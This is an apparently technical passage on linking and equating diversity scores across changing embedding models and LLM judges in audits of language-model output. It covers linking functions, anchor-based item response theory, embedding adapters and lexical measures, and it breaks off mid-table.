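A link needs data that connect the two scales. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a handbook chapter on educational testing, lists several ways to collect such data. In the simplest, one group of people takes both tests. In another, two groups each take a different test plus a shared set of anchor questions.

Crossed scoring is the single-group design applied to texts instead of people. The design is easier to use with texts, because a student who has just taken one exam may be tired or better prepared for the next. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) makes the same point about language models as test takers. In its benchmarks, every model answered every question, so all of the models could serve as the link between separately calibrated sets of questions.

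If the old version of the instrument still runs, the auditor should use both versions to score outputs from the new generation of models as well as older ones. Otherwise, the link is based only on older outputs, and the auditor has to assume that it also holds for the new generation.

### Four linking functions

Let x be a collection's score under the new version and y its score under the old one. The linking function ℓ(x) estimates the old score from the new one. The simplest is a constant shift, which adds the difference between the two averages:

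$$\ell(x)=x+(\bar y-\bar x)$$

A linear link also adjusts for a difference in spread, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores:

$$\ell(x)=\bar y+\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,(x-\bar x)$$

Suppose an old and a new embedding model are each used to compute Vendi scores for the same five collections of 100 texts. The old scores average 40 and the new scores average 30, and the old scores are spread twice as widely. To convert a new score x to the old scale, the constant shift gives x + 10 and the linear link gives 2x − 20.

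| Collection | Old version | New version | After constant shift | After linear link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 31 | 22 |
| 2 | 30 | 23 | 33 | 26 |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | 42 | 44 |
| 4 | 50 | 34 | 44 | 48 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The constant shift is off by 11 points for the first collection and 10 for the last, while the linear link is never off by more than 4. For a new generation that scores 27, the shift gives 37 and the linear link gives 34. If the previous generation scored 40 on the old scale, the auditor would report a fall of 3 points using the shift and 6 using the linear link.

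An equal-percentile link matches scores by rank. If 30% of collections score at most 25 under the new version and 30% score at most 34 under the old one, it converts 25 to 34. With F for the share of collections at or below a score, the formula is

$$\ell(x)=F_y^{-1}\big(F_x(x)\big)$$

Monotone regression looks for the function that never decreases and comes closest to the old scores, which means that it minimises

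$$\sum_i\big(y_i-\ell(x_i)\big)^2$$

If two neighbouring collections score 32 and 34 under the new version but 45 and 41 under the old one, the conversion changes both new scores to 43, the mean of the two old scores.

Both of these functions can follow a curve, which may be necessary for Vendi scores. In the earlier example of anchor collections with 5 to 100 distinct ideas, where the new model added a shared component to every vector, one new point corresponded to about 7.6 old points between the two least varied collections and about 12 between the two most varied. For dispersion, multiplying by a constant is enough to correct for the same change. But flexible functions need more data. They would reproduce all five old scores in the table exactly because both versions rank the collections in the same order, so the perfect fit is little evidence that they would convert a sixth collection's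 score accurately.

### Linking with fixed anchor parameters

Item response theory, the statistical basis of many modern exams, links scores through a model of how each answer comes about. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, applied it to benchmark collections that keep gaining new datasets. Their formula for the probability that a language model answers question i correctly is

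$$P(y_i=1\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot\theta+d_i)}{1+\exp(a_i\cdot\theta+d_i)}$$

Here θ describes the model's abilities, aᵢ how strongly the question separates models with different abilities, and dᵢ how easy it is.

The method first estimates the parameters of one dataset's questions from the answers of many reference models, then selects a representative set of those questions as anchors. When a new dataset arrives, the method estimates the parameters of its questions while keeping those of the existing anchors fixed. A new model then answers only the anchors. Re-estimating everything each time would shift the ability estimates of earlier models, so they would no longer be comparable with those of later models.

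With 100 anchors per dataset, the method predicted accuracy on the full datasets to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error stayed low as the collection grew. Averaging accuracy on 100 random questions ranked the models almost as well. Its rank correlation was 0.91 on one collection, compared with 0.94 for the method, and both scored 0.98 on the other. The method's advantage was larger with fewer anchors.

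On one of the two collections, the method needed about 100 reference models to be reliable. An audit of one model doesn't have that many generations, but a novelty audit can use texts in place of reference models. Let θ be the novelty of a text, and let a and d describe a judge that answers "novel" or "not novel". The auditor estimates θ for a few hundred anchor texts under the old judge, keeps those values fixed, and estimates a and d for the new judge.

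Suppose the old judge has a = 1 and d = 0. It calls a text with θ = 0 novel 50% of the time and a text with θ = 1 novel 73% of the time. If the new judge has a = 1 and d = 1, it calls the first text novel 73% of the time, so 73% from the new judge indicates the same novelty as 50% from the old one. A fall in a toward zero would show that the judge had become worse at distinguishing more novel texts from less novel ones. The model can't correct for a new judge that ranks texts in a different order, because it assumes that both judges respond to the same θ.

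### When linked scores are interchangeable

In educational measurement, linking the scores of two tests is called *equating* only if it then no longer matters which test a person took. *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (Kolen and Brennan, 2014) lists several properties that equating should have, including symmetry, the same specifications for both tests, and the same result across groups. Testing specialists also expect the two tests to be equally reliable. Diversity scores meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

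The two instruments have to measure the same construct, the quality that the scores are supposed to represent. If one embedding model responds to meaning and the other to style, the Vendi scores computed with them measure different constructs, even if a formula puts them on one scale. Two releases of the same embedding model are more likely to measure the same construct, but the auditor still has to check, for example with the anchor collections described earlier.

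Equal reliability means that the scores contain similar amounts of noise. A noisier exam gives a weak student a better chance of passing by luck, and a noisier judge in an audit can distort the slope of a linear link. Suppose real differences in novelty have a standard deviation of 10 points under both judges, but only the new judge adds noise, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Its scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, so the slope is 10/12.5 = 0.8. Noise averages out over many texts, so a real 5-point fall in a generation's average still appears as 5 points under the new judge, but the link shrinks it to 4. The auditor can reduce this error by averaging several ratings per text before fitting the link.

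Symmetry requires that converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score. The constant shift and the linear link always meet this requirement, and an equal-percentile link does if both distributions are continuous. Ordinary regression doesn't because, as Holland explains, the line for predicting Y from X is not the inverse of the line for predicting X from Y.

This matters for trends because a regression line's slope is the linear link's slope multiplied by the correlation between the two versions. In the table above the correlation is 0.98, so the difference is negligible. If it were 0.6, regression would use a slope of 1.2 instead of 2 and convert a 3-point fall into a 3.6-point fall instead of a 6-point one. Monotone regression isn't symmetric either, since it also predicts one score from the other.

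The hardest condition for an audit to meet is that the linking function should be the same for every group. The groups here are kinds of text, such as early and late generations, short and long answers, or different languages. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced two measures of how far linking functions differ between subpopulations, both of them root-mean-square differences between the groups' functions and the function for the whole population.

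Suppose a new score of 30 corresponds to 40 on the old scale for early generations but to 43 for late ones. With equal weights, a pooled linking function converts 30 to about 41.5, so the root-mean-square difference at that score is 1.5 points. The error in comparing an early generation with a late one is twice as large. If both score 30 on the new version, the pooled function shows no change, whereas the old version would have shown a rise of 3 points.

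In the multilingual comparison by Davey and colleagues, a pair of embedding models fails this condition badly. To convert average dispersion under BGE-M3 to the scale of text-embedding-3-small, an auditor would multiply by 1.26 for human answers but by 1.10 for language models' answers. A link fitted only on human texts would convert the language models' 0.130 to 0.163 instead of the correct 0.143.

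### Where linking worked and where it failed

Sunkavalli tested linking after the switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which had lowered the average essay score by 133 points. In a simulation, Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 human-scored essays and then used both versions to score unchanged essays. Calibration reduced the average false decline from 133 points to 0.1. Results from single calibrations had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so an auditor who calibrated once could still see a false change of up to about 13 points in either direction.

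The simulation was a favourable case because the calibration essays came from the same pool as the essays whose scores they were used to correct. If the two samples differ only by chance, the average error should be close to zero. But a new generation of an audited model can differ systematically from the old one.

Calibration was also much less accurate for individual essays than for the average. Across the judges, the typical error against human scores was 191 points before calibration. Calibrating on 100 essays reduced it to 160 with a constant shift, 154 with a linear link and only 178 with an equal-percentile link. The difference between the shift and the linear link was too small to show which was better. The equal-percentile link had overfitted the 100 essays.

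A constant shift assumes that the judge is equally strict with weak and strong texts. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Strictness also differed between the Portuguese and English essays, by as much as 0.84 standard deviations for some judges. An auditor should therefore not apply a link estimated on essays to short stories.

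Zhang and Yang had less success with research proposals. They planned in advance to fit a straight line to 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap between old and new scores on other proposals. The line failed this test for both Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's gap went from 0.18 standard deviations to 0.20 in the opposite direction, and Gemma's grew from 0.06 to 0.74. The old Gemma had given all the anchors scores between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope.

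A more representative sample helped only Qwen. When Zhang and Yang fitted the line on 80 randomly chosen proposals, it met their requirement in 77% of trials for Qwen and 23% for Gemma. Even a line fitted on the full pool hardly narrowed the gaps for individual proposals. The standard deviation of those gaps fell from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

More flexible functions did not solve the problem. Zhang and Yang also fitted several functions on 40 anchors and used them to predict the new judge's score for each remaining proposal from the old one. The average errors, in points, were:

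| Function | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Constant shift | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Linear | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| Equal-percentile | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Monotone regression | 0.85 | 1.37 | 0.10 |

For Gemma, every linking function was worse than leaving the scores unchanged. Mistral's low errors are misleading because a function that always returns the one score the new judge commonly gives will predict that judge's scores well but is useless for tracking novelty.

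Gemma is 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old judge on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so no constant shift can correct the difference. If one generation produced only proposals like the weakest third and the next produced only proposals like the strongest, Gemma would show an improvement 1.23 standard deviations larger than the old judge would, with or without the shift.

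The two studies are compatible, because Sunkavalli corrected an average for an unchanged mix of essays, while most of Zhang and Yang's tests concerned individual proposals or samples that differed from the anchors. An audit plots averages, which are easier to correct than individual scores. However, the mix of texts may change between generations, and the audit is meant to detect that change.

### Small samples of collections and collapsed generations

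A judge gives 500 stories 500 ratings, which is plenty of data for linking an old judge to a new one. A Vendi score, computed from a model's embeddings, describes a whole collection, so the same 500 stories yield one score if they form a single collection, or 50 if they answer 50 prompts with ten outputs each. How well the auditor can estimate a link between Vendi scores therefore depends on the number of collections rather than the number of texts.

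An archive of four generations with 100 prompts each provides 400 collections. They are not fully independent, since the same prompts recur, but they usually cover a wider range of scores than four generation averages would. The auditor can draw further samples if the archive holds more outputs than the audit normally scores, but overlapping samples contain much of the same information, so a thousand of them don't count as a thousand separate collections.

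If the link is curved, the auditor needs to convert each prompt's score before averaging. Suppose new scores of 3, 5 and 7 correspond to old scores of 3, 8 and 19. Two prompts that score 3 and 7 have an average of 11 after conversion. Averaging them first gives 5, which converts to 8.

A second problem arises when diversity collapses. In the table of five collections, the new scores run from 21 to 40. If a new generation scores 8, the linear link returns 2 × 8 − 20 = −4, although a Vendi score cannot be lower than 1. An equal-percentile link or monotone regression without extrapolation would return 20, the lowest old score in the table. That looks plausible but would hide how severe the collapse was.

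*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in benchmarks, where estimates of a model's ability become imprecise when that ability falls outside the range the anchor questions cover. Its method generates new questions near the model's level when needed. An auditor can similarly extend the overlap with collections that have very little variety, such as many rewordings of two or three stories. One point linking the old and new scores is known without fitting, because a collection of identical texts has a Vendi score of 1 under every embedding model.

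### Measuring each generation against human texts

Another approach avoids linking functions. The auditor collects human answers to the audit's prompts once, scores them with every instrument version, and reports the ratio

$$R(v,g)=\frac{S(v,g)}{S(v,H)}$$

where S(v, g) is the score of generation g under version v and H is the human corpus. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model's outputs are 60% as varied as the human ones by this measure. The human collections need the same number of texts per prompt as the model's.

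The instrument effect cancels in the ratio of two scores if the new version multiplies both by the same factor. This happens with dispersion when a new embedding model only adds a shared component to all vectors. Suppose human texts all have a similarity of 0.3 to each other and model texts 0.5. Their dispersions are then 0.7 and 0.5, so the model texts have 71% of the human dispersion. Adding the shared component from the earlier example divides both dispersions by 7/3, and the ratio stays at 71%. The Vendi scores of 100 texts don't fall in proportion, so their ratio rises from 43% to 62% even though the texts are the same.

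If the new version instead adds the same amount to every score, the auditor should report the difference from the human score. A linear change combines both effects, and cancelling it takes a second fixed collection L with low variety:

$$Q(v,g)=\frac{S(v,g)-S(v,L)}{S(v,H)-S(v,L)}$$

In the table of five collections, the old score is 2x − 20, where x is the new score. If the human corpus scores 60 under the old version and 40 under the new one, and the low-variety corpus scores 20 under both, then a generation that scores 40 under the old version and 30 under the new one has the same Q in each. The old scores give (40 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.5, and the new scores give (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. The simple ratio to the human corpus would have risen from 67% to 75%.

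None of these formulas helps if the new version treats human and model texts differently. In the data from Davey and colleagues, switching from text-embedding-3-small to BGE-M3 lowered the dispersion of the language models' answers by 9% but raised the ratio of model to human dispersion by 14%, from 42% to 48%. Normalisation would have made the distortion larger and reversed its direction. With Qwen3-Embedding, normalisation helped slightly, because the models' dispersion fell by 6% and the ratio by only 4%.

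A human corpus can also become a less reliable baseline for novelty ratings over time. If a later judge has learned the human texts or their ideas in training, it may rate them as less novel, which would make the audited model look more original by comparison.

### A series with five generations and two changes

Suppose an auditor uses version A of an instrument for the first two generations, B for the next two and C for the fifth. At each change, the auditor scores the most recent generation's 100 prompts with both versions. From these scores, the auditor estimates that a B score of x converts to 2x − 20 on A's scale, and that a C score converts to B's scale when divided by 2. The auditor has also kept the outputs and can score all of them with C.

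| Generation | Version in use | Original score | Linked to A's scale | All generations scored with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| 2 | A | 38 | 38 | 57 |
| 3 | B | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| 4 | B | 26 | 32 | 52 |
| 5 | C | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The original scores suggest a sharp drop in generation 3 and a large recovery in generation 5, but both the linked series and the re-scored series show a decline. They differ in the size of the decline (10 points versus 7) and in whether anything changed between generations 1 and 2. The links combine to a slope of 1 between A and C, so a difference in scale does not explain these discrepancies. Either C responds to different features of the early outputs, or the links contain errors.

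Errors accumulate across a chain of links. If each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the variances add, so the standard deviation after k links is √k points, or 2 points after four links. If every link had the 6.6-point error from Sunkavalli's simulation, the standard deviation after four would be 13.2 points. Independence is an optimistic assumption. If every new judge favours long answers a little more than the last, and each link leaves an error of 1 point in the same direction, the total error after four links is 4 points.

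Slopes can magnify the error further. In the example, a 1-point error in the link from C to B becomes 2 points on A's scale. Combining this with a 1-point error in the link from B to A gives an error of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 points for generation 5. The 10-point decline since generation 1 is well beyond that, but the 2-point decline between generations 4 and 5 is not if the auditor compares the linked scores. C has scored both generations directly, so the auditor can compare 52 with 50 without any link error.

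Scoring more outputs from generation 5 wouldn't reduce the link error, because that error shifts the results for all prompts together and so doesn't average out. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, similarly warn that one mistake in a score conversion can affect every examinee.

Linking C directly to A can shorten the chain. The auditor still has A's scores for generations 1 and 2, which average 39, and C gives the same outputs an average of 57. Subtracting this 18-point difference from generation 5's score on C puts it at 32 on A's scale, compared with 30 through the chain. The direct link avoids the second conversion, but it assumes that the difference measured on the two oldest generations also holds for the newest.

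For most audits, re-scoring the whole archive gives the better main series. It has no link error, and a thousand outputs per generation take little compute to embed or judge. Re-scoring also changes the published history whenever the instrument changes, so the auditor should keep the old chart with its version labels. The newest version of the instrument may also have weaknesses that the old one lacked, such as hindsight about ideas that were new when the model produced them. A linked series is useful for checking the re-scored one, or for keeping a published scale when some old outputs are missing.

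### When to mark a series break

A series break tells readers not to compare scores across that point. The decision depends on what the overlap shows:

| Result of the overlap | How to continue |
|---|---|
| One function fits all kinds of text, and its error is small compared with the changes that matter | Publish the linked scores with their error |
| The versions rank collections differently by more than rerun noise | Re-score the archive, or mark a break if the outputs are gone |
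| Links for different kinds of text differ by more than the smallest change worth reporting | Re-score the archive, or mark a break if the outputs are gone |
| The new generation lies outside the fitted range | Add less varied collections to the overlap, or mark a break if the old version is gone |
| The new version no longer separates varied from uniform collections | Do not adopt it |
| The old version and the old outputs are both gone | Mark a break |

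Comparisons within each side of a break remain valid. If version A showed a fall from generation 1 to 2 and version B shows a fall from generation 3 to 4, the auditor can report both declines. The change between generations 2 and 3 remains unknown, so the chart should leave a gap there instead of joining the two points.

The auditor should choose the linking function and the largest acceptable error before seeing the new generation's score. In the table of five collections, a new score of 27 became 37 with a constant shift and 34 with a linear link. An auditor who chose between them after seeing that score could halve the reported decline.

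## Mapping new embeddings into the old embedding space

Linking converts a finished score from one scale to another. An auditor could instead convert the new model's vectors to approximate those the old model would have produced for the same texts, and then compute the diversity score. Engineers already have methods for this, but they developed them for search.

A search system embeds every document once and stores the vectors. When a user enters a query, the system embeds it with the same model and returns the documents with the closest vectors. If a company switches to a new embedding model, the system can't compare new query vectors with the stored ones, because each model uses its own coordinates. Re-embedding a billion documents is expensive, and impossible if the company no longer has them. An adapter avoids re-embedding by converting each new query vector into the old coordinates.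 To train one, engineers need paired vectors, which they get by embedding a sample of texts with both models.

### Rotations, linear maps and small networks

Let the rows of a matrix X be the new vectors of the sample texts, and the rows of Y the old vectors of the same texts. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation R, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings the two sets closest together:

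$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F^2$$

The mapping R should minimise the sum of the squared distances between the converted vectors and their old counterparts. The singular value decomposition of XᵀY splits this matrix into two rotations, P and Qᵀ, with a set of stretching factors between them. Leaving out the stretching gives the solution, R = PQᵀ.

A linear map can also stretch and shrink the vectors. It uses any matrix A and a constant vector t, and minimises the same kind of error:

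$$\min_{A,t}\sum_i\lVert x_iA+t-y_i\rVert^2$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large entries in A, which makes the estimate more stable when there are few pairs. A small neural network can also learn a nonlinear map. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) trains a network with 256 hidden units that adds a correction to each new vector, again minimising the mean squared distance between the corrected vectors and the old ones.

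### How well adapters work for search

Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, tested rotations on seven text embedding models, using every combination of query model and document model on three search tasks. They scored the searches with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. Searches across models failed almost completely without alignment but worked with it. On two of the three tasks, a stronger query model could bring large gains even though the document vectors stayed the same. The improvement levelled off at about 10,000 paired texts.

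Vejendla simulated an upgrade from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to all-mpnet-base-v2 on three collections of a million texts. The correct results for a query were its nearest neighbours under the new model, and recall@10 was the share of these that appeared in the first ten search results. With a rotation, recall@10 reached 95% to 97% of its level under full re-embedding, and with the neural network it reached 98% to 99%. Mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when a correct result appears earlier, was slightly lower. When the old vectors came from GloVe, a much simpler method, the network reached only 72% of the recall of full re-embedding.

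These figures are surprisingly high. A perfect adapter would give each query its old vector, so the search would return what the old model returns. Recovering 99% of the new model's neighbours this way would mean the two models almost always agree on which texts are closest. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. For ten pairs of text models, 11% to 29% of the new model's top ten results were not in the old model's top fifty.

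Zhao and colleagues also tested five families of adapters on 15 pairs of models, measuring recall of documents that people had judged relevant. Rotations reached between 6% and 99% of the new model's recall. In an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the old model found 83% of the relevant documents and the new one 88%, but the best adapter found only about 56%. Adapters beat the old model in only one of the 15 pairs, the upgrade from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 Embedding model, and by less than half a percentage point.

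Later adapters add other goals to the squared error or replace it. Chivukula, Wang and Yoon (2026), in *ERA*, warn that an adapter trained on few texts can reduce its average error by squeezing all converted vectors into a narrow cone. Their adapter therefore maximises the cosine similarity between each converted vector and its target, and adds a penalty on the similarities among the converted vectors:

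$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)^2$$

where ŷᵢ is a converted vector and B is the number of texts in a training batch. They converted vectors from Google's text-embedding-004 to the coordinates of gemini-embedding-001. On Arguana, a collection of arguments, nDCG@10 was 0.459, against 0.340 for an adapter trained on squared error alone. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the two were practically equal.

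The penalty helps with search but is risky for a diversity audit because it pushes the similarities between texts toward zero, whatever they were under the old model. This tends to raise dispersion, so an auditor who used this adapter could get a higher diversity score partly because of how the adapter was trained.

### Why rotation cannot rescue the series

Rotating the new vectors has no effect on the diversity score. For a square orthogonal matrix, RRᵀ = I, so

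$$(XR)(XR)^\top=XRR^\top X^\top=XX^\top$$

The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner products of all pairs of text embeddings, which are their cosine similarities if the vectors have length 1. Dispersion and the cosine-based Vendi score depend only on these similarities, so both keep exactly the values they had under the new model.

In the earlier example, switching to a new embedding model lowered the Vendi score of 100 texts from 44.8 to 7.2. Alignment maps the new vectors into the old model's coordinates, so they can be used together with the old vectors, but the score is still 7.2 and can't be compared with scores from the old model.

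The proof also holds if the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions and the auditor pads the shorter ones with zeros, as Maystre and colleagues did. It fails if the map reduces the number of dimensions, because that discards part of each vector. The score can then change, but there is no reason to expect it to match the old one.

For search, preserving the new model's similarities is an advantage. Maystre and colleagues found that rotations worked better than unrestricted linear maps when the query model was stronger, probably because a linear map distorts what that model has learned. In *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, Byun (2026) trains a neural adapter with extra terms that preserve the new model's distances and angles. An auditor who wants to continue an old series needs to preserve the old model's distances instead.

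Maystre and colleagues also proved that some rotation brings the average squared distance between new and old vectors down to at most √(2d)·ε, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' similarities for the same pairs of texts. But when ε is small, the auditor hardly needs the rotation, because the two models' dispersions already differ by no more than about ε.

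### How squared-error maps lose variance

Linear maps and neural networks can change the angles between vectors, so they could in principle reproduce the old scores, but training them on squared error creates a different problem. Suppose the new model gives two stories the same vector, while the old model placed them far apart because of their style. An adapter has to convert both to the same point, so it loses the difference in style. The point with the smallest total squared error is the midpoint between their old vectors.

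The same happens to a lesser degree whenever the new vector doesn't fully determine the old one. Let x be the new vector of a random text and y its old vector. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average old vector among texts with that new vector, m(x) = E[y | x]. The variance of the old vectors then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\lVert y-\mathbb E y\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert m(x)-\mathbb E y\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert y-m(x)\rVert^2$$

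The first term on the right is the variance of the converted vectors, and the second is the variance the map does not explain. The mean squared distance between two random texts is twice the variance, so if the map explains 80% of the variance, the mean squared distance falls to 80% of its old value.

For an ordinary linear map with a constant term, this holds exactly on the texts used to fit it. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) proves a related result for maps without a constant term. On centred training data, the converted vectors never vary more along their main direction than the target vectors do along theirs, even without the ridge penalty, which shrinks the converted vectors further. The proof covers only the training data, though Shigeto and colleagues expect new data to behave similarly.

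Cosine similarity complicates the calculation because it rescales every vector to length 1. Averaging makes the converted vectors shorter, and rescaling stretches them again, which restores some of the lost distance. If all converted vectors have the same length and the map explains a share r of the variance within a large set, an old dispersion of D becomes

$$D'=\frac{rD}{1-(1-r)D}$$

With r = 0.8, this gives:

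| Dispersion under the old model | Half the mean squared distance after conversion | Dispersion after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Rescaling restores more of the score for varied sets than for uniform ones, so the auditor can't correct all generations with one factor. The converted vectors also differ in length, and rescaling stretches the shortest ones most. These may come from the texts that the map predicts worst.

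A high share of explained variance can also mislead if the auditor calculates it over the whole archive. Suppose the old vectors have a total variance of 0.5, with 0.4 from differences between prompts and 0.1 from differences between answers to the same prompt. A map that captures only the differences between prompts would explain 80% of the variance but give all answers to a prompt the same vector, so every dispersion score in the audit would be zero.

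The map's fit can also change from one generation to the next. If two generations would both have had a dispersion of 0.50 in the old space, but the map explains 80% of the variance for the earlier one and 60% for the later one, the converted scores are 0.44 and 0.38. The chart would then show a decline caused entirely by the map. This is a real risk because the training pairs come from earlier generations, and the newest generation's text may be different.

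The map's errors may be largest on rare texts. A type of answer that makes up one in a thousand training texts contributes little to the average error, so the map can fit it poorly and still have a low average error. When Vejendla examined searches that the neural adapter had failed to recover, many involved people or companies that were rare in its training data, and others involved texts on the boundary between two topics. This was a qualitative check on one collection, but it is worrying for an audit of model collapse. If the map moves rare answers toward the common ones, the score will barely change when the rare answers later disappear.

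Choosing varied training texts can help. Chivukula and colleagues repeatedly added the document least similar to those already chosen. With 400 documents, their measure of agreement with the target model's own top ten results on Arguana was 0.57, compared with 0.36 for random selection. On SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, agreement was lower than with random selection (0.25 compared with 0.30) because the method chose too many outliers.

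No published study seems to have computed dispersion or a Vendi score from converted vectors. Chivukula and colleagues infer from a drop in search quality that vectors collapse without their penalty, but good search results don't show that conversion preserves diversity scores. A component shared by all vectors doesn't change any ranking of neighbours, so recall could be perfect even if the Vendi score had fallen sharply.

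### When an adapter is a reasonable last resort

An auditor who still has the archived texts can embed them again with the new model and doesn't need an adapter. An adapter is worth considering if the old model and most of the early texts are gone but the old vectors for those texts survive. The auditor also needs paired vectors, for instance from several thousand surviving texts that the new model can embed. Vejendla's network recovered over 97% of recall with 5,000 pairs, but an archive with a thousand outputs per generation would need every output from five generations to supply that many.

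Linking final scores is simpler than training an adapter, and the same pairs may be enough to do it. But an adapter learns from single texts, whereas a link between Vendi scores needs many collections. An adapter also lets the auditor compare a new generation's answers directly with early ones that survive only as vectors. Such comparisons need care because the alignment is never exact. In *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*, Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026) aligned two models for images and text and found that the same input still had noticeably different vectors. If the two vectors of one text have a similarity of 0.8, the Vendi score counts that text as 1.38 items instead of one.

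Converting vectors to another embedding space tends to shrink the diversity scores computed from them. Converting new vectors to the old space therefore tends to exaggerate a decline, while converting the stored old vectors to the new space could hide one.

To check an adapter, the auditor can set aside all answers to some prompts, as well as the most recent generation that has old vectors. The auditor then fits the map on the rest and computes the held-out collections' diversity scores from both the converted and the true old vectors. Suppose the true dispersion falls from 0.34 to 0.29 between two held-out generations, but the converted one falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The map has missed two fifths of the decline, so it is unsuitable for tracking changes of that size. The test should include collections with little variety and some with a few rare answers.

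General measures of fit can't replace this test. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) checks converted embeddings of satellite data on held-out samples by squared error, cosine similarity, explained variance and overlap of nearest neighbours. None of these directly measures whether a set keeps its measured diversity. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict search quality from how closely a rotation fitted a separate sample of documents. The correlation was 0.76 across their ten pairs of text models, but they couldn't tell from the fit whether an adapter would beat the old model.

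Their choice of baseline is also useful for audits. An adapter should reproduce the held-out old scores better than a simple link fitted to the new model's unconverted scores. If it doesn't, the auditor should use the link. An adapter that passes this test is still untested on generations released after the old model disappeared, because nobody can compute the old model's true scores for them.

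## Checks that do not rely on the same models

Counts of repeated words or known answers don't depend on a model that may disappear, so anyone can apply the same counting rule years later. Counting has weaknesses too, but they mostly differ from those of an embedding model or a judge, so auditors can use counts to check both.

### Repeated wording

An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words. The distinct n-gram share of a set of texts is

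$$\text{distinct}_n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

It equals 1 if the texts never repeat an n-gram, and it falls as they repeat more.

A compression ratio also measures repetition. Programs such as gzip shrink a file by replacing any stretch of text that occurred earlier with a short reference to it. Jain and colleagues divide the compressed size by the original size, so a higher ratio means less repetition. One can calculate this by hand by measuring sizes in words and counting every repeated run of two or more words as one word.

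Suppose a model answers a request for a business idea three times. Here are three possible sets of answers:

- **Paraphrases:** "Visit homes and fix broken bicycles", "Repair damaged bikes on customer doorsteps", "Offer mobile cycle servicing for households"
- **Template:** "Start a business that repairs violins", "Start a business that delivers firewood", "Start a business that teaches swimming"
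- **Copies:** "Start a business that repairs violins", three times

| Set | Ideas | Distinct single words | Distinct word pairs | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1 | 18/18 = 1.00 | 15/15 = 1.00 | 18/18 = 1.00 |
| Template | 3 | 10/18 = 0.56 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 12/18 = 0.67 |
| Copies | 1 | 6/18 = 0.33 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 8/18 = 0.44 |

The paraphrases all describe the same bicycle repair service, yet they get the highest possible scores. The template set contains three unrelated ideas but scores closer to the copies than to the paraphrases.

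The share of distinct words also depends on the amount of text. If n answers use the same four template words and each adds two new ones, the share is (4 + 2n)/6n. It falls from 0.56 for three answers to 0.40 for ten and 0.34 for a hundred, although every answer adds a new idea. Longer answers also lower the share because words such as "the" recur. An auditor should therefore compare equal numbers of outputs and cut them to the same number of words, although the score then ignores whatever comes after the cut.

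gzip has two further quirks. It adds at least 18 bytes to every file, which inflates the ratio for one-line answers. It also looks for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes. Fifty answers of 2,337 characters, the average length in the study by Davey and colleagues, fill about 117 kilobytes, so gzip would miss a sentence that appears only in the first and last answers. Changing the order of the answers could then change the ratio.

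Jain and colleagues compared diversity measures with human labels. A measure of how few words two answers share had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's judgments, compared with 0.78 for the embedding measure and 0.28 for the compression ratio. The compression ratio did better within most types of task, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.72 in five of the seven, so its low overall figure may be partly due to mixing very short answers with long ones. Its correlation on creative writing was only 0.19, though this was based on just 15 pairs.

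Lexical measures, which work on wording alone, also have versions. The auditor has to record how the software treats capital letters and punctuation, how it splits words, and which compression program and settings it uses. With that record and the archived texts, anyone can reproduce the scores exactly.

### Questions with countable answers

Some prompts have a short list of possible answers, so the auditor can count them without measuring similarity at all. Jain and colleagues include requests to name a Spanish-speaking country, roll an imaginary die or name a Harry Potter book. If pᵢ is the share of responses that give answer i, the entropy and the effective number of answers are

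$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad N=\exp(H)$$

N is the Vendi score with a similarity of 1 for the same answer and 0 for different ones, so it needs no embedding model. Coverage is the share of the known answers that appear at least once. Suppose two generations each name a Harry Potter book 70 times:

| | Times each of the seven books appears | Effective number of answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
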